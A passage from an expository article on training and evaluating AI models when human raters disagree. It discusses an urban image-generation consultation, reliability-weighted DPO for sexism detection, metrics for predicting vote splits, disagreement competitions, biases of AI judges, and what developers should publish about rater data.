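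The improvement was greater on comfort and invitingness, while inclusivity and diversity got more neutral answers. *LIVS* notes that raters had also given the most definite answers on comfort and invitingness in the training data, and suggests that more data could help the other criteria. It may help less than hoped. A bench is easy to see in a picture, which would explain both why raters gave definite answers about comfort and why the model learned it. The tuned model drew clearer walkways and more seating, but did not reliably draw ramps, tactile paving or signs in several languages.

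Most participants preferred the tuned model by a modest margin. Two had no clear preference, and both had joined after the workshops that produced the six criteria. The researchers suggest that taking part in those workshops affects how people perceive the improvement. Two people are too few to establish this, and they may have had different tastes. Such an effect would matter because most residents at a real consultation will not have attended the workshops. Some participants with mobility difficulties were more likely to favour the tuned model, but no single demographic characteristic explained people's choices.

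### Why half the answers were neutral

The researchers offer several explanations. *LIVS* suggests that training may have changed the pictures too little for people to notice, which is plausible given the short training run and low learning rate. It also suggests that people may have found the two pictures equally good in different ways. The thesis adds that some criteria depend on symbols or local context that a picture doesn't show, that a rater's answers on different criteria may conflict, and that vague prompts lead to similar pictures. Pictures from human-written prompts did draw fewer neutral answers than pictures from GPT-4o's prompts. The June paper adds fatigue as a possible cause.

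The thesis tests some of these explanations by comparing how common neutral answers were across different kinds of picture pair. They were more common when the pictures looked alike or were of poor quality. But for inclusivity and diversity, they remained common even when the pictures were good and looked quite different. The thesis takes this as a sign that people hold conflicting values on these criteria.

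The check makes it unlikely that similar or botched pictures caused all the neutral answers, but it doesn't separate conflicting values from missing information. Someone looking at a clear, distinctive picture of a square may still not know whether a newcomer would feel welcome there, and would leave the slider in the middle just as someone with conflicting values would.

*The urban right to AI* proposes that a city should keep a public register of criteria, separating those people largely agree on from those still contested. For the agreed criteria, the city could combine judgements into a single standard. A high rate of neutral answers would lead to discussion instead of more training. The June paper would also bar a city from presenting generated pictures as evidence of public support. These limits are sensible, given that half the test answers neither favoured nor rejected the model,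 but no city has yet applied the scheme through a full cycle of buying, using and updating a system.

### Training a sexism detector on agreement

The sexism project started with more votes per item. In *RA-DPO*, Wang, Raeissi and colleagues (2026) used 6,920 English and Spanish posts from EXIST 2023. Six people had labelled each post as sexist (YES) or not (NO). The researchers trained on 5,536 posts and tested on 692. The main experiments used GPT-4o, and others used two much smaller open models from the Llama and Qwen families.

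For each post, the majority's answer became the winner and the opposite answer the loser. DPO therefore treats a 4–2 vote for YES the same as a 6–0 vote. A 3–3 vote has no majority, so half the raters rejected whichever answer became the winner. About 20% of individual votes contradict the label the model trained on.

Wang and colleagues then scored how reliable each training pair was:

$$R_{\text{train}}=0.8\,a+0.2\,(1-u)$$

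The agreement $a$ is the share of raters on the larger side, from 0.5 to 1. The uncertainty $u$, from 0 to 1, is the uncertainty in a separate model's ratings of how relevant each word is to sexism. Agreement dominates the score, so a post that split 4–2, which gets at most 0.73, always ranks below a unanimous one, which gets at least 0.8.

The researchers used agreement in two ways. In one, they kept only the 30% of pairs with the highest scores. In the other, which they call RA-DPO (reliability-aware DPO), they kept every pair but duplicated those on which at least five raters agreed. The table shows how each method changed the mix of training data.

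| Raters' split | All training pairs | RA-DPO, with copies | Top 30% by score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–0 | 33% | 40% | 100% |
| 5–1 | 30% | 37% | 0% |
| 4–2 | 26% | 16% | 0% |
| 3–3 | 12% | 7% | 0% |

The next table gives the results for GPT-4o. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to a model's performance on YES and NO posts. "Half the posts" means the 346 test posts that the system ranks as most reliable, based on the raters' actual agreement.

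| Training | Macro-F1 | Accuracy, all posts | Accuracy, half the posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.724 | 74.0% | 87.9% |
| Ordinary supervised training | 0.820 | 82.2% | 96.5% |
| DPO, all pairs | 0.821 | 82.5% | 92.2% |
| DPO, top 30% by score | 0.821 | 82.4% | 94.5% |
| DPO, random 50% | 0.814 | 81.6% | 94.5% |
| RA-DPO | 0.826 | 82.8% | 96.2% |
| DPO, 3–3 splits only | 0.653 | 69.7% | 77.5% |

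Training clearly helped, but choosing pairs by agreement did not. Across all the test posts, the differences between supervised training, RA-DPO and the DPO versions trained on at least 30% of the pairs could be due to chance. Random subsets did as well as selected subsets of the same size on every model and dataset tested. With only 554 pairs, the small Llama model did worse when trained on unanimous posts (0.512) than on a random selection (0.543). That gap disappeared when the normal mix of agreement levels was restored.

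Training may not have helped the small models on these posts. Without further training, adjusting how sure Llama had to be before answering YES gave a macro-F1 of 0.604, slightly above the 0.596 from DPO on all the pairs. Training improved GPT-4o more than any such adjustment could.

The poor result from training on 3–3 splits shows only that contested posts are useless when each is given one arbitrary winner. A model that learned to predict an even split on those posts would have learned something true about them.

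Apart from the one trained only on 3–3 splits, GPT-4o's trained versions matched the majority label on 63–67% of contested posts (those that split 3–3 or 4–2) and 91–94% of the rest. Going by the mix of splits in the training data, one of the six raters picked at random would match that label on about 61% of contested posts and 92% of the rest. These versions therefore agree with the majority about as often as an individual rater does, and much of their apparent error on contested posts comes from being scored against a single label.

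### Leaving contested posts to people

The project's larger gains came from letting the model decline to answer. This is called selective prediction: the system answers when it has enough reason to trust its answer and passes the remaining posts to a person. Wang and colleagues decide which posts to answer with a fuller version of the score:

$$R=w_1c+w_2a+w_3(1-u)$$

where $c$ is the model's confidence in its own answer. They fit the weights to predict when the model's answer matches the label. For RA-DPO on GPT-4o, the weights are about 0.15 for confidence, 0.83 for agreement and 0.03 for the word-level measure.

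Suppose $u$ is 0.4 for two posts. The first split 4–2 and the model is 90% confident about it, so the score is 0.70. The second was unanimous but the model is only 60% confident, so the score is 0.93. The system would pass the first post to a person sooner, although the model is much surer of its answer for that post.

RA-DPO was 96.2% accurate on the half of the posts that this score ranked as most reliable, compared with 87.9% when the system ranked posts by the model's confidence alone. But calculating the score requires six people's judgements of each post, and anyone who has those can find the majority label without a model.

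For new posts, the researchers trained another model to predict agreement from the text. Its predictions correlated only weakly with real agreement (0.35), and RA-DPO's accuracy on half the posts fell to 88.7%. Ordinary supervised training reached 95.1% without any information about agreement when the system ranked posts by the model's own confidence. On the small models, too, confidence alone beat the combined score for both RA-DPO and standard DPO, even when the score used the real votes. A developer today would have little reason to choose RA-DPO over the supervised model.

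The proposed rule for setting a cut-off, which balances accuracy against the share of posts answered, also rarely makes the system abstain. With RA-DPO on GPT-4o, the system answered 99.1% of posts with 83.5% accuracy. The 50% figures come from a fixed cut-off that the researchers chose to compare methods.

#### Does this keep the disagreement?

The method removes most of the disagreement during training. The top-30% version excludes every post on which anyone dissented, and RA-DPO gives such posts less influence if at least two people dissented. Even when a contested post stays in the training data, the method drops the minority's votes. Like RE-PO, it treats dissent as a sign that a label is unreliable.

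The system decides whether to answer using an agreement score, which reflects how many people dissented but not who they were or what they thought. A 4–2 vote for YES and a 4–2 vote for NO get the same score.

In 143 of the 692 test posts, no rater found any category of sexism. With the cut-off at half the posts, the system answered all of these but declined to answer on 59–66% of the posts in each category of sexism. Passing disputed cases to people is better than issuing a confident verdict, but it only postpones deciding whose judgement counts. If one moderator decides each case, one person's view replaces those of six people. If posts stay online while awaiting review, the delay also disadvantages the people who found them sexist.

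### What keeping the information would have required

The Montréal project recorded much more data than it used for training. Its dataset includes the slider positions and the separate answers on each criterion, so another team could make different training choices without recruiting new raters. Using the strength of people's preferences would require a loss with graded targets and some check that raters use the slider in similar ways.

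Preserving conflicts between criteria would require scoring each criterion separately and deciding explicitly how much each should count. In the existing model, how much each counts depends partly on the random draw and on how visible the criterion is. The researchers also trained some versions on a single criterion, and the results show that separating the criteria isn't enough. When asked for a shopping mall with ramps, the version trained on accessibility added more stairs.

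A loss that accepts ties could use the neutral answers. Finding out what those answers meant would have required an extra question when people gave them, such as a choice between "no difference", "can't tell from the picture" and "each is better in some way".

The sexism project could have kept its minority votes with the data it had. The service for fine-tuning GPT-4o did not accept soft labels, so Wang and colleagues tried them only on the small models, using supervised training. Soft labels gave a macro-F1 of 0.560 on Llama and 0.583 on Qwen, compared with 0.600 and 0.572 for RA-DPO. But the service did accept repeated rows, as RA-DPO's second copies show, so the researchers could have trained GPT-4o on pooled labels, using 33,216 rows instead of RA-DPO's 8,984.

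A cheaper version uses one randomly chosen rater's vote per post. Wang and colleagues did this with 554 random posts to measure how much noisy labels reduce performance, and macro-F1 fell by 1.7 points on Llama and 0.4 on Qwen. That small loss is worth accepting for labels that represent the minority in proportion to its size.

To reproduce the vote shares, the researchers would also have needed a β near 1, because the project's β of 0.1 would have exaggerated the majority's lead. They would have had to score the model's probabilities against the vote shares too, because accuracy against a majority label gives no credit for predicting that a third of readers would disagree.

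## Testing the model when no answer is correct

Suppose 60 people in 100 call a post sexist. A model that always answers YES matches the majority label every time, while a model that answers YES 60% of the time, as people do, matches it only 60% of the time. Accuracy against majority labels thus rewards a model for never giving the minority's answer. Scoring single answers against individual votes has the same flaw, because the model that always answers YES matches 60% of the votes and the model that varies its answers matches only 52% (0.6² + 0.4²).

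A model that predicts judgements should predict how raters will split, or how each one will answer. For a model that generates pictures or text, the developer needs to know who prefers its outputs and how varied those outputs are.

### Scoring predicted splits and individual raters

A common measure for a predicted split is the Manhattan distance, which adds up the errors over all the possible labels:

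$$D=\sum_k |p_k-\hat p_k|$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of raters who chose label $k$, and $\hat p_k$ is the share the model predicted. If raters split 60–40 and the model predicts 70–30, it is off by 0.1 on each label, so the distance is 0.2. A prediction of 100–0 has a distance of 0.8.

The simplest measure for individual raters is the error rate, the fraction of raters whose answer the model gets wrong. Suppose six people answer YES about a post and four answer NO. The table compares three sets of predictions.

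| Model's predictions | Matches the majority | Distance | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES for everyone | Yes | 0.8 | 40% |
| Six YES and four NO, with eight people wrong | Yes | 0 | 80% |
| Six YES and four NO, with two people wrong | Yes | 0 | 20% |

Majority accuracy can't distinguish these models. The distance can't distinguish the last two, which matters if the developer wants to personalise. The error rate also needs breaking down by person, because if the same four people always dissent, a model that follows the majority is always wrong about those four and always right about the other six.

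### Competitions in predicting disagreement

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes Learning with Disagreements, a public competition that used both kinds of measure. Fifteen teams submitted predictions on up to four datasets, covering irony, sarcasm, paraphrase and whether one sentence follows from another. For answers on a numerical scale, the organisers used measures that penalise a prediction more the further it is from the rater's answer.

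The largest dataset had 18,778 short online exchanges in nine languages. Raters said whether each reply was ironic.

| Predictions for irony | Distance from vote shares | Error rate for individual raters |
|---|---|---|
| Best system | 0.422 | 28.9% |
| The most common answer every time | 0.518 | 31.6% |
| Random | 0.687 | 49.9% |

With two labels, a distance of 0.422 means the best system missed the vote share by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for predicting the most common answer. Some of that error was unavoidable, because each exchange had only about five raters. If a population splits 60–40, a model that predicts exactly 60–40 will still have an average distance of 0.33 from the votes of five random people. With 100 raters per item, the average distance would be about 0.08.

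Predicting each rater's answers was harder. On irony, only the winning team did significantly better than guessing the most common answer, and by under three percentage points. Leonardelli and colleagues suggest that the large number of raters, 506, made this difficult. The winning system gave a language model as many of a rater's past answers as possible, which helped a great deal. Adding the rater's demographic details made almost no difference. The top three teams overall predicted individual answers first, then added them up to get the vote shares.

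The January call for the workshop's next edition, LINGUIST List's *5th Workshop on Perspectivist Approaches to NLP at LREC 2026* (2026), doesn't mention another round. The nearest successor is the 2026 EXIST competition on sexism, which moved from tweets to memes and short videos. According to EXIST 2026's *Why EXIST?*, 122 teams submitted 1,306 sets of predictions, and 523 of those sets gave probabilities to compare with the raters' vote shares.

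The organisers also scored systems against majority labels, but for the question of whether a meme is sexist, they left out every meme on which the six raters split 3–3. These are the most contested memes, and there are probably many of them. *Human-Centered Multimodal Fusion for Sexism Detection in Memes* (2026) reports low agreement on that question for the competition's training memes, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.28, and a kappa of only 0.10 on whether a meme belongs to the category of misogyny and non-sexual violence.

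Fasulo, Gravina and colleagues (2026), in *AI Wizards at EXIST 2026*, trained their system directly on the raters' vote shares. It ranked first on the vote-share leaderboard for sorting memes into types of sexism, and fourth on the other two meme tasks. But training on vote shares doesn't guarantee a good result. The system in *BioSentinel at EXIST 2026* (2026) also used them, and it came 40th on one vote-share leaderboard with a score of 0.32, compared with 0.28 for giving every meme the same typical split.

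### Does learning to reason help?

In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) had language models predict how raters split on hate speech, emotions in online comments, and the chatbot answers in HelpSteer2. They compared DeepSeek-R1 models, which learned to reason on problems with checkable answers, with ordinary chat models built on the same base models.

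On contested items, the reasoning models came closer to the true vote share than the ordinary models in only 18% of 50 matched comparisons. Asking the ordinary models to think step by step before answering helped in 70% of comparisons. On randomly chosen items, the reasoning models had no consistent advantage or disadvantage.

Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which a reasoning model and an ordinary model gave different predictions. In 85% of them, the reasoning model assumed that everyone would apply the labelling guidelines the same way, while the ordinary model considered people's different backgrounds. Training on problems with one right answer may have encouraged the reasoning model's assumption.

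Tests that use only contested items favour models that predict near-even splits. In these sets, the minority was always between a third and a half of the raters, so a model that answered 50–50 every time could never be wrong by more than 17 percentage points. A small model trained on HelpSteer2 votes missed by only 9 points on the contested pairs, while the best language model missed by 18. But on random pairs, the small model's predictions had almost no correlation with how much people disagreed (0.003). It had probably learned to predict a near-even split for most pairs. A fair test needs both contested and ordinary items, and should check whether the model can tell them apart.

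The DeepSeek-R1 models date from early 2025, and newer models seem to detect some human disagreement. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models could answer "hard to say". Every model gave this answer more often when three human raters split 2–1 than when they all agreed, and most often when all three raters gave different answers. This shows that the models can identify contested questions to some extent, but not that they can predict how many people will take each side.

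### How well could any model do?

As a working rule, a developer shouldn't expect a model to predict people's choices more accurately than people repeat them. In the three-day retest of chatbot answers described earlier, people repeated 68% of their choices, so a program that stored each person's first choices and used them as its predictions would have been right 68% of the time.

A perfect model could do somewhat better by knowing which option each person picks more often. If people repeat a fraction $R$ of two-way choices, and the two occasions are independent, the highest possible accuracy $A$ satisfies

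$$R\;\le\;A\;\le\;\frac{1+\sqrt{2R-1}}{2}$$

If people repeat their choices 68% of the time, the highest accuracy a model can reach is between 68% and 80%. It is 80% if people pick their favourite 80% of the time on every pair, and 68% if they are certain about 36% of the pairs and choose at random on the rest. A model with 70% accuracy on these choices might therefore have little room to improve.

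When tastes conflict, a shared model's maximum possible agreement with people's choices is lower. If people split 60–40 on a pair, no single answer can match more than 60% of their choices, however consistent each person is.

### Who prefers a generator's outputs

Developers usually test a generator by asking people to compare its outputs with those of an older model. The overall win rate can hide a loss for the minority. Suppose 80% of people prefer pictures of leafy squares and 20% prefer paved ones. The old model draws leafy squares 60% of the time and paved ones 40%, while the new model always draws leafy ones. When both pictures are leafy, each model wins half the time. When the old model's picture is paved, everyone picks their favourite type. The new model therefore wins 62% of comparisons overall, but only 30% among people who prefer paved squares.

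| People | Share of the population | New model's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Like leafy squares | 80% | 70% |
| Like paved squares | 20% | 30% |
| Everyone | 100% | 62% |

A developer who published only the 62% would be presenting the disappearance of paved squares as a general improvement.

People's tastes may not follow groups such as age bands, so it is also worth calculating a win rate for each person and looking at the people for whom the new model does worst. Chance will make these win rates vary. Someone who would prefer the new model 62% of the time in the long run could easily prefer it in anywhere from 40% to 85% of 20 comparisons. The developer should check whether the results vary more than that.

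Every win rate also needs the share of neutral votes beside it, which was just over half in the Montréal test.

Win rates don't directly show whether a model has begun to repeat itself. To check, the developer can generate ten outputs for each prompt before and after training, and compare how similar the ten are to each other. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a narrow range is right where people strongly agree, so more variety isn't always better. A more useful test is to show people all ten outputs and ask whether any suits them. In the example, the new model would fail this test for everyone who wants a paved square.

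### Small groups and new people

Averages can also hide errors in a model that predicts judgements. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 80% of one group and 20% of another, equally large group choose option A. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second is wrong about both, but its overall prediction of 50% is correct.

Results for small groups are imprecise. The table gives the approximate 95% margin of error for an evenly divided group in which each person answers once.

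| People in the group | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 25 | ±20 percentage points |
| 100 | ±10 |
| 400 | ±5 |
| 1,000 | ±3 |

A test with 1,000 people can therefore reveal a lot about the whole population but little about narrow subgroups. Dividing them by two genders, five age bands and four religions makes 40 groups with an average of 25 people each. Even if the model served all 40 equally well, about two would appear to differ from the rest by more than the margin of error.

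Asking each person more questions helps less than recruiting more people. Ten people who make 40 comparisons each give 400 answers, but if answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.2, the 400 provide only as much information as about 45 independent answers. The margin of error is then about 15 percentage points, instead of the 5 expected from 400 independent answers.

A model also needs testing on people whose votes weren't in its training data. Every rater in the test data for Learning with Disagreements had also been in the training data, and Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge that the competition therefore didn't measure how well systems generalise to new people. A developer can choose a random sample of raters and leave all their votes out of training. To test a personalised model, the developer then gives it a few of each person's choices and has it predict the rest. The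 test items should also be new, because the model may otherwise have been trained on other people's votes on them.

Setting aside a whole group, such as everyone from one city, is a harder test. It gives some idea of how the model would do with a population the developer didn't recruit.

### AI judges on contested pairs

Human tests are slow and expensive, so developers often have a language model judge which of two answers is better. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues tested a widely used prompt for this kind of judge on pairs of answers that several people had compared. The table shows how often the judge picked a winner instead of calling a tie.

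| Human raters | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly called it a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Contested | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Contested, with significant preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

On MultiPref, the judge was as likely to name a winner when people disagreed as when they agreed. On HelpSteer2, it was slightly less likely to name one when people disagreed, except when they felt strongly on both sides. Naming a winner can be reasonable, since one side often has a majority. The problem is that a benchmark then counts a narrow majority as a full win, the same as a unanimous preference.

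Zhang and colleagues also examined WildBench, a benchmark built from real requests to chatbots. They used one of their reward models to find the 50 prompts most likely to divide people. On 21 of these, some chatbots complied with the request and others refused, and the benchmark's AI judge preferred compliance every time. On six others, a chatbot asked the user to clarify a vague request, and it lost five times. These numbers are small, and a model had predicted the disagreement. But the judge showed a similar tendency on MultiPref pairs where human raters had disagreed and only one answer complied. It preferred that answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A company that deliberately trains its chatbot to refuse or ask questions in such cases would lose points on the benchmark.

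#### Newer judges

Those judges dated from 2024. The closest test of current judges is in *Whose Gold?* (2026), which used three recent open models on MultiPref. On pairs where most crowd workers and most experts gave different verdicts, the models matched the crowd 40–46% of the time and the experts 33–34% of the time. Whether a judge "agrees with humans" therefore depends partly on which humans the researchers hired. Swapping the order of the answers also reversed the models' verdicts on 24–45% of pairs.

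Current judges disagree with each other too. In *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 21 models compared 50,013 pairs of answers. On 23% of the pairs, at least a third of the judges that picked a winner disagreed with the rest. The judges mostly saw the same qualities in the answers but weighted them differently, so choosing a judge also means choosing how much each quality counts. For example, 19 judges split 11–8 over two home workout plans. All 19 rated one plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent verdict on insight rated the other more insightful.

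A panel of judges helps less than one might expect. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that its ten judges tended to make the same mistakes and gave only about as much information as 3.5 independent judges would. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared 42 judges with people in eight languages. On subjective criteria, the judges agreed with each other as much as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58–66% as high as people's agreement with each other. Averaging the judges' scores brought them closer to the judges' shared standard rather than the human one. Most of the gap disappeared on the one criterion with a checkable answer.

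Some evidence also favours AI judges. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reviews studies in which strong judges matched the human consensus at least as well as individual people did. This makes them useful for finding out what most people prefer. However, a judge can beat individual raters at this test by always siding with the majority and ignoring the minority.

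#### What this means for training methods

An AI judge can exaggerate the benefit of a method that moves a model towards the majority. A judge that always prefers leafy squares would give the new model in the earlier example a win rate of 70%, compared with 62% from people as a whole and 30% from those who like paved squares. The gains reported for RE-PO came from AI judges, so they may be exaggerated too.

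A judge may also make the opposite error and penalise a method for preserving variety. In *PolyAlign* (2026), one AI judge rated such a method about as highly as ordinary supervised training, while another rated it much lower. *PolyAlign* therefore treats AI judges' scores as secondary evidence. Ding and colleagues also found that AI judges disagreed about which of their training methods was best and didn't reliably reproduce the human ranking. Their human raters disagreed a good deal too, so a judge that differs from one person isn't necessarily wrong.

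A developer can make an AI judge more suitable for subjective tasks by asking it what percentage of people would prefer each answer. In 98% of comparisons in experiments by Ni and colleagues, this method predicted the vote share on contested items better than sampling ten separate answers. A developer can also fit the judge to the target population. Cao, Liu and colleagues kept the judges' assessments of 87 separate qualities but learned new weights for them from existing preference labels, and average agreement with those labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. A developer could learn separate weights for each group of people. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) proposes adjusting a judge's internal activity so that its scores match the full spread of human ratings.

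Each of these methods still needs to be checked against human votes. To support a claim that a model serves a divided population better, those votes should come from that population and cover many pairs on which people disagree. AI judges are more useful for comparing early versions of a model, or for criteria on which they have been shown to agree with people.

### What to publish with a model

Other people can judge whose preferences a model reflects only if the developer publishes a few facts about the data and tests:

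- Who rated: how many people, how the developer recruited and paid them, how much each contributed, and how they differ from the target population.
- What the developer asked them: the exact question, instructions and answer options, and how often people gave the same answer when asked again.
- How the developer settled conflicts: the share of contested pairs, what happened to minority votes and ties, the rule for combining preferences, and the value of β.
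- Results by group: the number of people and the margin of error for each group, the share of neutral votes, the results for the worst-served individuals, and whether people or AI judges did the scoring.
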